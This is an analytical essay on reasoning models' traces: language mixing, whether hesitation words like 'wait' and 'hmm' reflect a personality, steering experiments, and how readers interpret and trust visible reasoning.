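They also tested individual switches by comparing the final answers QwQ reached with and without them. At places where QwQ changed language, they made it continue in the same language, and at some places where both languages were likely, they forced a change. Of 2,670 such cases from the Gaokao questions, the switch turned a wrong answer into a right one in 14% and a right answer into a wrong one in 10%. In the other 76%, it did not affect whether the answer was right.

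Even the 14% may include many chance results. A long trace can end differently after any small change, so replacing a Chinese word with a Chinese synonym might also correct some answers and make others wrong. Without testing such replacements, we cannot tell how often the change of language itself affected the answer.

Helpful switches may have something in common that can be detected in a model's activations. Li and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a switch would help, harm or have no effect. During a new trace, the software blocked switches that the probe marked as harmful and forced those it marked as helpful. Across five random train-test splits of the questions, accuracy rose by an average of 1.62 percentage points on MATH-500 and 2.92 on the Gaokao questions.

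These gains are small. Each test set held a fifth of the questions, so 2.92 points on the Gaokao is less than one question out of about 24, and 1.62 points on MATH-500 is between one and two out of 100. On a separate score, the probe gained a point for each good decision and lost one for each bad one. It averaged 0.00014 per switch on the Gaokao questions, which means its good and bad decisions almost cancelled out. That makes it hard to credit the probe with a gain in accuracy.

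### Harder problems and other scripts

In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on exam questions in 15 languages and on logic puzzles in six. In each puzzle, some characters always tell the truth and others always lie, and the model has to work out who is who. More characters make the puzzle harder.

Mixing was most common when the question was in neither English nor Chinese, and the traces then usually included English, Chinese or both. The final answers stayed much closer to the language of the question. Mixing also increased with difficulty. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output, the measure of mixing rose from 0.11 in elementary mathematics to 0.32 in high-school mathematics and 0.39 in college mathematics.

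Wang and colleagues measured language mixing by entropy, which is higher when languages share the text more evenly. They identified the language of each line, averaged each language's share over many traces, and calculated the entropy of those averages. A model that wrote half its traces in Hindi and half in English would therefore score high without ever switching languages within a trace. The measure may also miss switches within a line, which are common in QwQ's traces. The trend with difficulty is consistent across models, but part of it could come from models using English from the start on hard questions.

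To test whether the language of the trace matters, Wang and colleagues let the models reason only in chosen scripts. English and French both use the Latin script, so this controls the script but not the exact language. The table gives the percentage of logic puzzles solved, averaged over three models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output.

| Language of the question | No restriction | Own script only | Latin only | Chinese characters only |
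|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 35 | 5 | 59 | 39 |
| Arabic | 31 | 29 | 45 | 41 |
| Japanese | 32 | 33 | 53 | 31 |
| French | 70 | 71 | 71 | 51 |
| English | 83 | 82 | 82 | 57 |
| Chinese | 66 | 65 | 56 | 65 |

The paper's introduction reports relative gains of up to 110%. The largest gain for Hindi with Latin script was in the 70-billion-parameter model, which went from solving 33% of the puzzles to solving 71%.

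One result for Arabic questions does not fit the general pattern. Allowing both Arabic script and Chinese characters gave the best average, 50%, and one of the three models reached 81% this way, compared with 49% in Latin script alone. There is no obvious reason why Chinese characters would help with Arabic questions, so these traces are worth examining.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models using the logit lens, a method that takes the activations partway through a model and finds the token they would produce if the computation stopped there. For Hindi questions in the 70-billion-parameter model, these tokens were mostly in Latin script, and Hindi script appeared only in the last layers. As puzzles got harder, Latin script became more common both in these layers and in the written trace.

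They take this to mean that mixing reflects a preference in the model's internal processing. The correlation between the two is high, but it is based on seven difficulty levels, and any two quantities that both rise with difficulty will correlate. The dominance of Latin script in the middle layers is better evidence. A model that computes largely in terms of English words has to convert them to Hindi at the end, and an English word in the trace may be one that it did not convert.

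### Why the two studies mostly agree

Li and colleagues found that forcing models to use one language lowered accuracy, while Wang and colleagues found that restricting the script could raise it. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the large gains in the second study came from making models answer Hindi, Arabic and Japanese questions in a different script from the question's. These gains show that the models reason better in English than in Hindi, but they don't show that mixing languages is harmful.

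Allowing only the question's own script, which keeps English out of a Hindi trace, is closer to Li and colleagues' experiment. This restriction lowered accuracy from 35% to 5%. In both studies, then, accuracy could fall when a model was prevented from using a language in which it reasons well.

On Chinese questions, restricting the trace to Chinese lowered QwQ-32B-Preview's score on MATH-500 by 5.6 percentage points, but lowered the three distilled models' scores on the logic puzzles by only about one point. QwQ-32B-Preview mixes languages much more than those models. In Li and colleagues' count, it switched languages in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese questions, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, one of the three, did so in 21.2%. Banning English can have little effect on traces that contain hardly any. The puzzles also need fewer technical terms than mathematics does. Running QwQ-32B-Preview on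 the same puzzles would show whether the model or the task explains the difference.

### Choosing one language for the whole trace

If a model reasons better in some languages than in others, choosing one of the better ones at the start may be enough. Yong and colleagues made s1 reason in the language of the question instead of English. The 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 90.3% to 89.0% for languages with plenty of training text, such as French and Chinese, and from 73.9% to 65.4% for Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai.

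Translating "Wait" into the language of the question during budget forcing hardly changed the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy, at 87.8% compared with 87.4%. In the four languages with less training text, only 0.2% of the trace was in the intended language, so the model evidently continued in English after the translated "Wait".

In *x1*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose a language for each question. They first taught a model to reason in any of 30 languages, using its own traces and its translations of them. They then had it attempt each question once in English and once in another language, kept the attempt with the better answer, and discarded ties. Finally, they trained the original model on the attempts they had kept.

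The resulting models did better on average. On school arithmetic, scores rose by 0.45 percentage points for Qwen3-32B, 1.10 for Qwen3-4B, and 11.8 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. On cultural knowledge questions, a 7-billion-parameter distilled model improved from 38.6% to 49.0%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the choice of language affects reasoning, especially on cultural questions.

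Some of the improvement must have another source, because the models also got better when they answered without a reasoning trace and so had no reasoning language to choose. The same 7-billion-parameter model went from 29.6% to 44.8% on those cultural questions without a trace, a larger gain than it made with one. The training may have taught it something about how to answer such questions, whatever language it reasoned in.

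x1 is also a different behaviour from QwQ's. It uses one language throughout a trace, so its success is no evidence that changing language in mid-sentence helps. If anything, it shows that a model can benefit from another language without producing text that is hard to read.

### Mixing and the four readings

Some evidence supports the view that mixing languages is a skill. Access to English helps models with many questions in other languages, and the loss on MATH-500 suggests that even a model fluent in Chinese can depend on English words. But the evidence that models switch strategically is weak, since QwQ switched on the Gaokao questions where Chinese alone worked better.

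Inheritance from training data explains more of the details. Models move towards the languages that dominate their training data, and s1 quotes foreign-language questions because its English training examples quoted English ones. When QwQ describes a division by zero, it can continue with either the English term or a Chinese equivalent. Li and colleagues note that "undefined" takes one token, while each of two Chinese alternatives takes two. If the English word is common enough in mathematical training text, the model will sometimes write it, and rewarding correct answers will not discourage this.

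The same explanation works for "wait a minute" in a Chinese trace. Its appearance in English suggests that the model learned this particular expression as a way to begin a check. If the phrase were only a translation of a general internal signal to stop and check, we would expect it to be in Chinese, like the sentence around it. The phrase can still be useful, as the triangle problem shows.

Language mixing is evidence against one version of the personality reading, in which the developer shapes the voice to please readers. DeepSeek designed R1's conversational manner for its users, but it treated mixing as a fault and penalised it. Mixing could still belong to a character that the model learned from bilingual writers, although Li and colleagues note that people mix languages far more in speech than in the written text that models learn from.

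Researchers can also read too much into a switch. In a sentence about finding a more elegant method, Li and colleagues' probe changed the Chinese word for "elegant" to the English one. They explain that calling one's own solution elegant can sound immodest in Chinese, so the English word avoids "cultural awkwardness". That explanation would suit a bilingual person who chose the word with a listener in mind, but they had trained the probe only to predict whether a switch would lead to a correct answer.

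## Whether the self-talk amounts to a personality

Saying that a model used an English word in a Chinese trace because it wanted to sound modest treats the model as a person with a character. Hesitation markers are easy to read the same way, because an unsure person would also write "Hmm" and "I'm not super confident".

People normally use the word "personality" for behaviour that lasts. Someone who hesitates over one hard decision may only have a hard decision to make. We call people hesitant if they do this in many situations and more than others do, and we expect it to show in other ways too, such as how long they take to order lunch. For the self-talk, this suggests four tests:

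- The manner should be stable, so that a model writes in much the same way about algebra as about a poem.
- It should be distinctive, which means that two models should differ more from each other than one model differs between tasks.
- It should go with other traits. A model that writes hesitantly should also be cautious in its answers, for example.
- It should survive a request to change it. If a model drops the manner as soon as a user asks, the manner is more like a display setting.

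These tests do not measure whether the model feels anything. A well-written fictional character would pass all four, and Marks and colleagues think of an AI assistant as this kind of character.

### What DeepSeek chose

DeepSeek explains many features of R1's manner in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. It calls the motivation for R1's first fine-tuning data "primarily product-driven". For example, R1-Zero tended to write "we", but DeepSeek chose "I" for R1 because users find the first person engaging.

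The company also favoured traces that begin by making sense of the problem and then reason in detail, reflecting and verifying along the way. R1's habit of checking its work therefore results partly from this preference, although the original traces came from R1-Zero.

DeepSeek wanted plainer traces for very easy sums, so it had its chat model DeepSeek-V3 write some based on a sample for 5 + 4. The sample begins "I need to add the numbers 5 and 4" and reaches 9 without a "hmm". A training trace for a competition problem opens with "Alright" and soon continues "Hmm, okay, let me break this down". R1's training data so already contained more hesitation on harder problems, though R1 still hesitated over the robe problem.

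DeepSeek classed about 200,000 of the 800,000 examples in the later training set as unrelated to reasoning. They included writing, translation and some software engineering. For some of these, DeepSeek-V3 wrote a reasoning trace too, following three principles of style:

- Paragraphs should be short and easy to digest.
- The tone should be conversational, natural and engaging, without technical formatting.
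- Most importantly, the trace should begin with the user's whole situation, including who the user is and what they need but have not said.

DeepSeek asked for reasoning traces that open with thoughts about what the user really wants, and this opening can make a trace seem to come from a considerate person. The table matches features of R1's manner with the company's decisions.

| Feature of R1's traces | What DeepSeek did |
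|---|---|
| "I" and "let me" | Put the training traces in the first person |
| Conversational tone | Had people rewrite some traces and a language model rewrite more |
| Reflection and checking | Preferred traces that contained them |
| Short paragraphs without headings | Asked for concise paragraphs and plain text |
| Attention to the user's needs | Asked for traces that begin with the user's situation |
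| One language throughout | Filtered out or translated mixed traces, and rewarded consistency |

These decisions bear out the warnings from DeepSeek and from Marjanović and colleagues against taking R1's manner as a sign of human likeness.

Later training for helpfulness probably had less influence on the tone of the trace. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the helpfulness reward depended only on the final summary, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The harmlessness reward depended on the trace as well. Both rewards applied only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning. R1's friendly tone therefore comes mostly from the examples it imitated.

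DeepSeek's design choices could have given R1 a personality, much as upbringing shapes people. But R1's manner can be explained more simply as the result of separate decisions. If so, DeepSeek could change one feature without affecting the others, whereas changing one feature of a single character should tend to change the rest.

### Claude's thinking without character training

Anthropic did not apply its character training to the thinking of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose raw traces users could read, because it wanted Claude to have as much freedom as possible to reach the answer. In *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), which introduced the model, the company warned that the thinking might seem "more detached and less personal-sounding" than Claude's usual answers. It expected some users to find this frustrating.

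Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a more personal voice in its answers than in its trace, whereas R1's trace is chatty and its answers are formal. In both models, the livelier text was the one the developer had tried to give a voice.

This counts against a personality on the third test. If R1's chatty, unsure manner were a trait of the model, we would expect some of it to appear in the answer, as a nervous speaker usually remains nervous when summing up. The difference in style does not by itself rule out a personality, since people also write differently in a diary and in a letter, but a diary and a letter by the same person usually have something in common. Nobody has yet shown what R1's trace and answer have in common beyond their content.

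Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also relevant to Marks and colleagues' claim that AI assistants are human-like by default. Anthropic trains Claude to be warm and empathetic and to have good character, but Marks and colleagues argue that this training does not explain why Claude seems human in the first place. In its 2025 announcement of the model, Anthropic reported that some of its researchers with backgrounds in mathematics and physics found Claude's thinking "eerily similar" to their own, with Claude exploring many angles and checking its answers two or three times.

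Claude's thinking resembled human thinking even without character training, though it lacked some of the warmth. This suggests that a model can learn to think aloud like a person from its ordinary training, but needs extra training to acquire a particular personality. The evidence is only Anthropic's account of one model and its staff's impressions. Anthropic did not publish a comparison of versions whose thinking did and did not receive character training, and outsiders cannot check its current models because these return at most a summary of the trace.

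### Several characters in one trace

Kim and colleagues make the best-developed case for character, though not for a single personality. They think a reasoning trace resembles a conversation in which different speakers propose ideas and object to them. They collected traces from R1 and QwQ-32B on 8,262 problems, along with responses from ordinary chat models.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro served as the judge. It counted the voices in each trace, described the expertise of each voice and assigned every word to one of them. It also filled in a ten-question personality test for each voice, with two questions on each of the "Big Five" traits used in psychology (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

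Gemini found five voices in a trace about a chemical synthesis. One was a critical checker with low agreeableness and high conscientiousness, and another was an open-minded expert who recalled similar reactions. It found seven in a trace about rewriting the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", including an inventive voice that suggested new wordings and a disagreeable, anxious one that objected whenever a suggestion changed the meaning. DeepSeek-V3's responses to the same two tasks had only one voice each.

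For each trait, Kim and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the voices' scores within a trace. The table shows how much this spread differed between each reasoning model and a chat model made from the same base, after adjusting for the number of voices. A positive number means the reasoning model's voices were more varied.

| Trait | R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
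|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | +0.57 | +0.83 |
| Agreeableness | +0.30 | +0.49 |
| Openness | +0.11 | +0.27 |
| Extraversion | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.29 | −0.40 |

Kim and colleagues point out that human teams show a similar pattern. According to research they cite, teams tend to do better when their members vary in extraversion and neuroticism, and worse when they vary in conscientiousness.

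The researchers tested the judge on transcripts of 1,196 public debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers. It assigned 82% of words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four.

This shows that Gemini can tell real speakers apart, but every debate had at least two speakers. One person thinking aloud may also suggest an idea, object to it and then give it up. If Gemini found three voices in a recording of one person solving a problem, its count for R1 would mean much less. Kim and colleagues could test this with transcripts of individuals working aloud. Gemini did find single voices in DeepSeek-V3's responses, but those responses contained hardly any objections, so they do not show whether Gemini would mistake one person's objections for a second voice.

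The trait scores may also repeat what a reader can already see in the trace. One question in the test is whether the person tends to find fault with others, so a passage that objects to an earlier step will score low on agreeableness. A wide spread in agreeableness then shows that the trace contains both proposals and objections, which is true of most careful reasoning.

Even if the voices are real, they do not give the model a stable personality. The chemist and the critic of prose come from different tasks, and Kim and colleagues do not report whether the same set of voices keeps returning. They do report that R1's traces become more conversational on harder problems, with questioning and disagreement on graduate-level science questions but very little on simple logic exercises. A person may also talk more when a problem is hard, but the skill reading predicts this pattern without assuming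 that the model has a character.

### Strengthening a feature for surprise

Kim and colleagues also changed the manner directly to see what else would change. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable kind of text. Theirs had 32,768 features for one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output.

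They picked a feature that responds to expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!". About two-thirds of the texts that activated it were conversations. While the model worked, they added this feature to its activations at every token, or subtracted it. The task was Countdown, a game in which the player has to reach a target using a given set of numbers. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for instance, the player can reach 32 as

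(30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32

The model solved 27.1% of 1,024 such problems normally, 54.8% with the feature strengthened and 23.8% with it weakened.

Strengthening the feature also led to more questions and answers in the trace, along with more changes of perspective, self-disagreement, checking of results and intermediate goals. It activated hundreds more of the features that Kim and colleagues had classed as related to personality or expertise, even after they adjusted for trace length. This is the best evidence that the manner passes the third test, because a single change altered many kinds of behaviour together.

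However, all of these changes are within the trace. A trait such as caution should also affect what the model does outside it, for example by making the model more likely to answer that it could not find a solution. Kim and colleagues did not test this.

Strengthening the feature raised accuracy by 27.7 percentage points, while weakening it lowered accuracy by only 3.3. If the model's usual performance depended heavily on this kind of surprise, we would expect a larger loss. The feature is also not typical. Kim and colleagues chose it by hand from a list of conversational features. Strengthening a random conversational feature raised accuracy by only about 4 points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one.

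Countdown may also favour this treatment. The player has to try many combinations and can tell at once whether one works, so anything that makes the model try again is likely to help. An "Oh!" followed by a new attempt would do this without giving the model a personality. Kim and colleagues estimated how much of the effect came through checking, backtracking and planning. The share was

0.066 / (0.228 + 0.066) ≈ 22%

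Some of the other 78% could come from extra attempts. Letting the unchanged model make as many attempts as the steered one would test this.

They also trained small base models with reinforcement learning. Models first fine-tuned on dialogues improved faster than models first fine-tuned on monologues, especially early in training. This suggests that a conversational form can help a model learn to solve problems. But a scripted exchange between a proposer and a critic can help even if neither has a personality, so the result supports the view that self-talk is a skill at least as well as the view that it is a personality.

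### Distress in Claude's transcripts

Some self-talk is much more emotional than "Hmm". *Answer Thrashing*, part of an unofficial digest of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes episodes in which the model keeps writing an answer that contradicts its own reasoning. In one, it repeatedly writes "81.0 mW" although its reasoning gives 405 or 810, and then writes "AAAAAA. I keep writing the wrong number!" In another, it repeatedly types the same wrong variable name in a program and adds "I literally cannot help myself".

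The model usually recovers and finishes the task, but occasionally it stops and returns an empty answer. Such episodes occur in about one transcript in 10,000. According to the digest, they are about 70% rarer than in Claude Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of roughly one in 3,000 for the earlier model.

Section 5 of the digest reports how language models judged the emotional tone of Claude's transcripts. During reinforcement learning, 75.4% were neutral, 18.4% mildly positive, 3.6% mildly negative and 0.1% strongly negative. The negative transcripts came with repeated failure. In ordinary use, between 88% and 96% were neutral, and negative tone appeared almost only when the model had failed and the user had criticised it.

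These figures are compatible with a disposition, because a calm person may still lose patience after failing at the same thing many times. To establish one, we would need to know how often the model stays calm after repeated failure. Outbursts in most such cases would be a regular reaction, while outbursts in one case in a hundred would look more like rare accidents of sampling. We can't tell which is true from the share of all transcripts that contain outbursts, since most transcripts contain no repeated failure.

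The reaction also differs between Claude models. In simulated conversations, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 became more negative in tone as the conversation went on, but Mythos Preview did not. If the self-talk amounts to a personality, that personality belongs to a particular version rather than to Claude in general.

The model's self-talk in these episodes is partly true. It does keep writing the wrong number, as the transcript shows. The capital letters and exclamation mark also suggest panic, which readers can't confirm from the text.

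Researchers could use a probe for distress to look for a matching internal state, but the reading would be hard to interpret by itself. A model that writes a story about a frantic character must also represent panic in some way. If the probe responds just as strongly to the story, it detects the idea of panic rather than a state of the model. Researchers could also test the probe on traces with the same repeated failure but a calm tone. If it responded to those as well, the internal state could occur without outward agitation, so a calm trace would not prove that the state was absent.

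### Comparing models and tasks

If the self-talk amounts to a personality, it should be stable across tasks and differ between models. Kou and colleagues' measurements allow a rough test of both. The table shows how many times per 1,000 tokens three 7-billion-parameter models wrote "wait". Two are versions of OLMo-3, one trained with zero-RL and one, called Think, that learned from reasoning traces before reinforcement learning. The third learned from R1's traces.

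| Test | OLMo-3, zero-RL | OLMo-3 Think | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.37 | 4.90 | 4.75 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.63 | 5.22 | 6.04 |
| AMC 2023 | 9.78 | 4.33 | 3.93 |
| GSM8K | 17.10 | 3.32 | 3.37 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.22 | 2.34 | 4.10 |

The zero-RL model fails the stability criterion, since its highest rate is 78 times its lowest. The worked examples in the MMLU-Pro prompt may explain the lowest rate, but even without MMLU-Pro, the highest rate is more than twice the lowest. The other two models are steadier, with highest rates about twice their lowest.

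Those two models fail on distinctiveness instead. On the four mathematics tests, their rates never differ by more than 0.82, while each model's rate varies by at least 1.9 between tests. The number of times "wait" appears in a solution is therefore a better clue to the problem than to which of the two models wrote it. MMLU-Pro is the exception, with a difference of 1.76 between the models.

Some models do have their own verbal habits. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B tends to use "but" and "perhaps", and it opens sentences with "but" several hundred times as often as with "wait". Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning writes "wait" 1.56 times per 1,000 tokens on MATH-500, about half the rate of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Developers can also change the rate a lot from one version to the next. Huawei's openPangu-Embedded-7B wrote "wait" 1.41 times per 1,000 tokens, but version 1.1 wrote it only 0.44 times.

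This manner of writing resembles a regional accent, because one model can acquire it from another by fine-tuning on its traces. Of 14 models fine-tuned on traces, 13 picked up "wait" this way. An accent is stable, it distinguishes one group of speakers from another, and most people can't drop theirs completely when asked. But it shows where people learned to speak, and very little about whether they are patient or brave. A manner of writing could therefore pass every test except the third and still not be a personality.

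Models might still be recognisable from their traces as a whole, since a single word is a crude measure of manner. Researchers could train a program to identify which model wrote a trace using solutions to algebra problems, then test it on traces about poems and travel plans. If it still recognised the models, their manner would be stable and distinctive. The program might separate R1 from gpt-oss but confuse R1 with Qwen3, since Marjanović and colleagues found that Qwen3 reasoned much like R1 and gpt-oss did not.

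### Asking for a different manner

In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether users can change how a model writes its trace. They paired 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense with six kinds of instruction, and gave the resulting prompts to six open models, including R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. Each instruction applied either to the reasoning or to the answer. A program checked whether the model followed it.

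On average, the models followed 57.3% of the instructions about the answer but only 15.6% of those about the reasoning. No model wrote its reasoning entirely in capital letters or in JSON, a data format that programs can read. When a user told R1 to reason about 10 + 5 in fewer than five words, it gave the correct answer, 15, but its trace began "Hmm, the user wants me to reason with responses under 5 words" and continued past the limit.

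The score for word limits overstates how well models follow them, because Kwon and colleagues set each limit so that 20% of a model's traces would meet it without any instruction. A model could therefore score 20% while ignoring the instructions.

The models seem to keep this manner even when asked to change it, but this is weak evidence of a personality, because they also failed to leave out commas when asked. The test would support a personality only if models followed requests about tone less often than requests about punctuation or layout, and none of the six kinds of instruction concerned tone.

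Training is a more likely reason for the failures. R1, which DeepSeek had rewarded for keeping to a target language, obeyed every instruction to reason in a particular language. Developers seem to have given models little practice in following other instructions while they reason. When Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on traces that followed instructions, its score rose from 11% to 27%. That is still low, but it shows that training can reduce the failures.

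Yu and colleagues came closer to testing tone when they instructed models to use formal, objective language. Models responded unevenly, but if the self-talk were a personality trait, they should have resisted the instruction more consistently.

A better experiment would ask models to sound certain, cheerful or formal while they reason, and test whether they follow these instructions as well as neutral ones of similar difficulty. It should also record what else changes. If a model that followed the instruction to sound certain also checked its work less and qualified fewer of its answers, its hesitant manner would be connected to the rest of its behaviour, as a personality trait would be.

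## What readers infer from the hesitations

Readers often form an impression of a model's character without such tests. Qwen's developers attributed wonder and doubt to QwQ, and some of Anthropic's researchers recognised their own way of working in Claude's thinking. People draw similar conclusions about each other from small words in conversation, often correctly. Research on speech helps explain why these inferences work between people and how far they can work for a reasoning trace.

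### What "um" tells a listener

Clark and Fox Tree (2002), in *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking*, argue that "uh" and "um" are English words with their own meanings. In their account, speakers say "uh" to announce a short delay and "um" to announce a longer one. Their main evidence comes from 50 British conversations, mostly among academics, recorded between 1961 and 1976. They used only speakers who did not know they were being recorded. A further delay followed "um" 61% of the time and "uh" 29% of the time.

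In a 1993 experiment, Smith and Clark asked 25 students 40 questions each, such as which sport the Stanley Cup belongs to. Students took 8.83 seconds to answer when they began with "um", 2.65 seconds when they began with "uh", and 2.23 seconds when they used neither. The students chose between the two words before they had found the answer, so they must have had some sense of how hard it would be to find. A listener who hears "um" therefore learns something about the speaker's state of mind, though not whether the answer will be right.

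Listeners can infer more from a hesitation word than a delay. Clark and Fox Tree draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's theory that listeners ask themselves why a speaker is saying something at that moment. In one conversation, a man who has been reading novels says "um" twice before he remembers the title *Lord of the Flies*. His listener can work out that he wants to keep talking, can't think of the title, and is still trying. If he had gone silent, he might have seemed distracted. In another conversation, a woman says "now I have to see the uh", and the other person finishes her sentence, as she wanted.

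Speakers can also comment on their own talk with words such as "well" and "oh", which linguists call discourse markers, or with "I mean", "no" and "sorry". "Wait" has a similar function in a trace when it interrupts the algebra to introduce a question about the last step.

Some researchers think "um" is only a symptom of trouble, not something the speaker means to communicate. In their 2014 reply to critics, *On thee-yuh fillers uh and um*, Clark and Fox Tree point out that speakers often run "the" and "uh" together as "thee-yuh", which requires having already planned the "uh". On either view, listeners can reasonably infer from an "um" that the speaker is having trouble, since a symptom is also evidence of its cause.

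### What carries over to a trace

In conversation, listeners can draw inferences from "um" because the speaker is under time pressure and has some sense of how the search for words is going. The speaker also wants the listener to know about the delay, and both know what "um" means. A reasoning trace meets some of these conditions better than others.

A model's hesitation words best meet the condition of shared meaning, since models learn from human text how people use words like "hmm" and "wait". They also partly meet the condition about the speaker's state, because the use of "wait" depends on how the work is going. In the test with planted errors, "wait" was more likely after a wrong step than after a correct one.

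A language model isn't under the time pressure that a speaker is. It does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so it has no silence to fill before a difficult word. The nearest thing to a delay is extra text. Researchers could adapt the Stanley Cup experiment by counting the tokens a model writes between "hmm" and its next result, and comparing the count with those from similar problems where it doesn't write "hmm".

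It is also doubtful that a model writes "hmm" to inform a listener. Grice's question assumes that a speaker chose the word for a listener, but R1-Zero's training rewarded only correct answers in the right format. DeepSeek later gave R1 a conversational style because users liked it. The best explanation of a particular "hmm" may therefore be that DeepSeek's training examples contained one in similar places.

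Clark and Fox Tree note that dictionaries define "um" as an expression of doubt or uncertainty. The dictionaries based this on how novelists and playwrights imitate speech, not on recordings. A novelist has plenty of time to find the next word, and writes "um" to show that a character is unsure. Because language models learn mostly from written text, they may have learned "hmm" largely as writers use it, to convey a state of mind. This would help explain why their hesitations seem so expressive.

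### Guessing which sentence mattered

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which parts of a trace influenced what the model wrote next. They used traces from R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 easy GSM8K problems. They chose a target sentence, removed one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model write the target again at temperature 0. They counted the removed sentence as an influence if the target's meaning clearly changed.

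Readers saw a reasoning trace up to a target sentence and had to choose which of four candidate sentences had influenced it. As a hint, they saw how the target would begin without the influential sentence. Eighty native English speakers with university degrees answered the same 50 questions. They chose correctly 29.0% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Neither a scientific background nor more time on a question made a significant difference. The most popular choice was right on only 40% of the questions.

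In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The candidates include "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" and a sentence that restates the numbers. The "Hmm" sentence is correct, because without it the model continues with "So first, maybe I should find" instead of the target.

A hesitant phrase can therefore affect a trace in ways readers don't expect, in this case by changing how the explanation proceeds. But this example makes readers look worse than they are. Removing the sentence that restates the numbers had no effect, probably because the model could still read them in the problem. A reader who chose that sentence correctly identified where the trace first mentions the 60 metres, but not what led the model to repeat the figure at that point.

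Readers might do better on longer problems, where some numbers appear only in the trace. In a problem about a dance class, at least half of them correctly chose "Let me calculate 25% of 16" as the sentence that influenced "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." Readers also scored higher on R1's traces (37.8%) than on Qwen3's (20.9%).

### Two self-checks that look alike

Levy and colleagues measured how one sentence affects another, which may make no difference to the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step on the answer itself. They cut a trace just before a step and had the model finish it 50 times, then did the same from just after the step. If V is the share of the first set that reach the trace's original answer and Q is the share of the second set, the advantage of the step is

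A = Q − V

In one trace on a geometry problem, the model writes "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup. Let me check again." This step has an advantage of zero. The model later writes "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." This leads it to find a wrong sign, and the chance of reaching its correct final answer rises from about 52% to about 94%.

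Du and colleagues say the two steps look equally important from the text alone. But the second is more specific, and a reader who checked point A could also find the wrong sign. Readers who follow the mathematics have a clue they would miss from the tone alone.

If the model would almost always have done the same calculation anyway, a step has zero advantage even when the answer depends on it. The first self-check may have added nothing because the model was already likely to look for the error in some other way.

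Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it very probably changed the chance of the original answer by more than 10 percentage points. In one test set of traces from the small model Qwen3-1.7B, only 1.8% of steps qualified with thinking mode off, and an even smaller share did with it on. In correct solutions, steps that dealt with uncertainty were among the kinds most often consequential. Readers therefore have reason to pay attention to hesitations, but they still have to work out which ones matter.

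Du and colleagues asked language models to rate the importance of steps, and the models did badly. The best one beat chance, but its score was only about a ninth of the highest that measurement noise allowed. The researchers then trained models specifically for the task and looked at the 0.5% of steps each model rated most important. In solutions with wrong answers, 55% to 60% of these steps were consequential. In correct solutions, only 8% to 16% were, although about 72% was possible.

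The consequential step may be easier to find in wrong solutions because it is often the one that states the final answer. The step that makes a correct solution work, which is the nearest thing to a real "aha moment", is harder to find. The judges were models, so the results do not show how well people would find these steps.

A long trace can also mislead readers about how hard a problem is for the model. In 61% of its traces with thinking mode on, Qwen3-1.7B was more likely than not to reach the correct answer from every point in the trace, compared with 24% with thinking mode off. Du and colleagues conclude that thinking mode helps mainly because more problems are effectively solved before the response begins.

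This conclusion goes too far, because the model still reasoned in each of the 50 continuations. The figures show that its reasoning usually led to the correct answer, but not that it already knew the answer. Still, a reader who sees hundreds of steps cannot infer from them that the model was likely to fail.

### Whether visible reasoning earns too much trust

DeepSeek warned that R1's first-person style might lead users to trust it too much. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether seeing R1's reasoning has this effect. They showed high-school graduates R1's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could not have solved the problems themselves.

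Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw R1's raw trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer. Each group had 25 people. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The table's percentages of wrong answers accepted are calculated from the accuracy figures that Palod and colleagues report.

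| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 47.3% |
| Raw trace | 76.0% | 55% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 40.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, the trace made people about 15 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer but only about 2 points more likely to accept a wrong one, so false trust was lower with the trace than without it. These figures do not clearly support the study's conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative".

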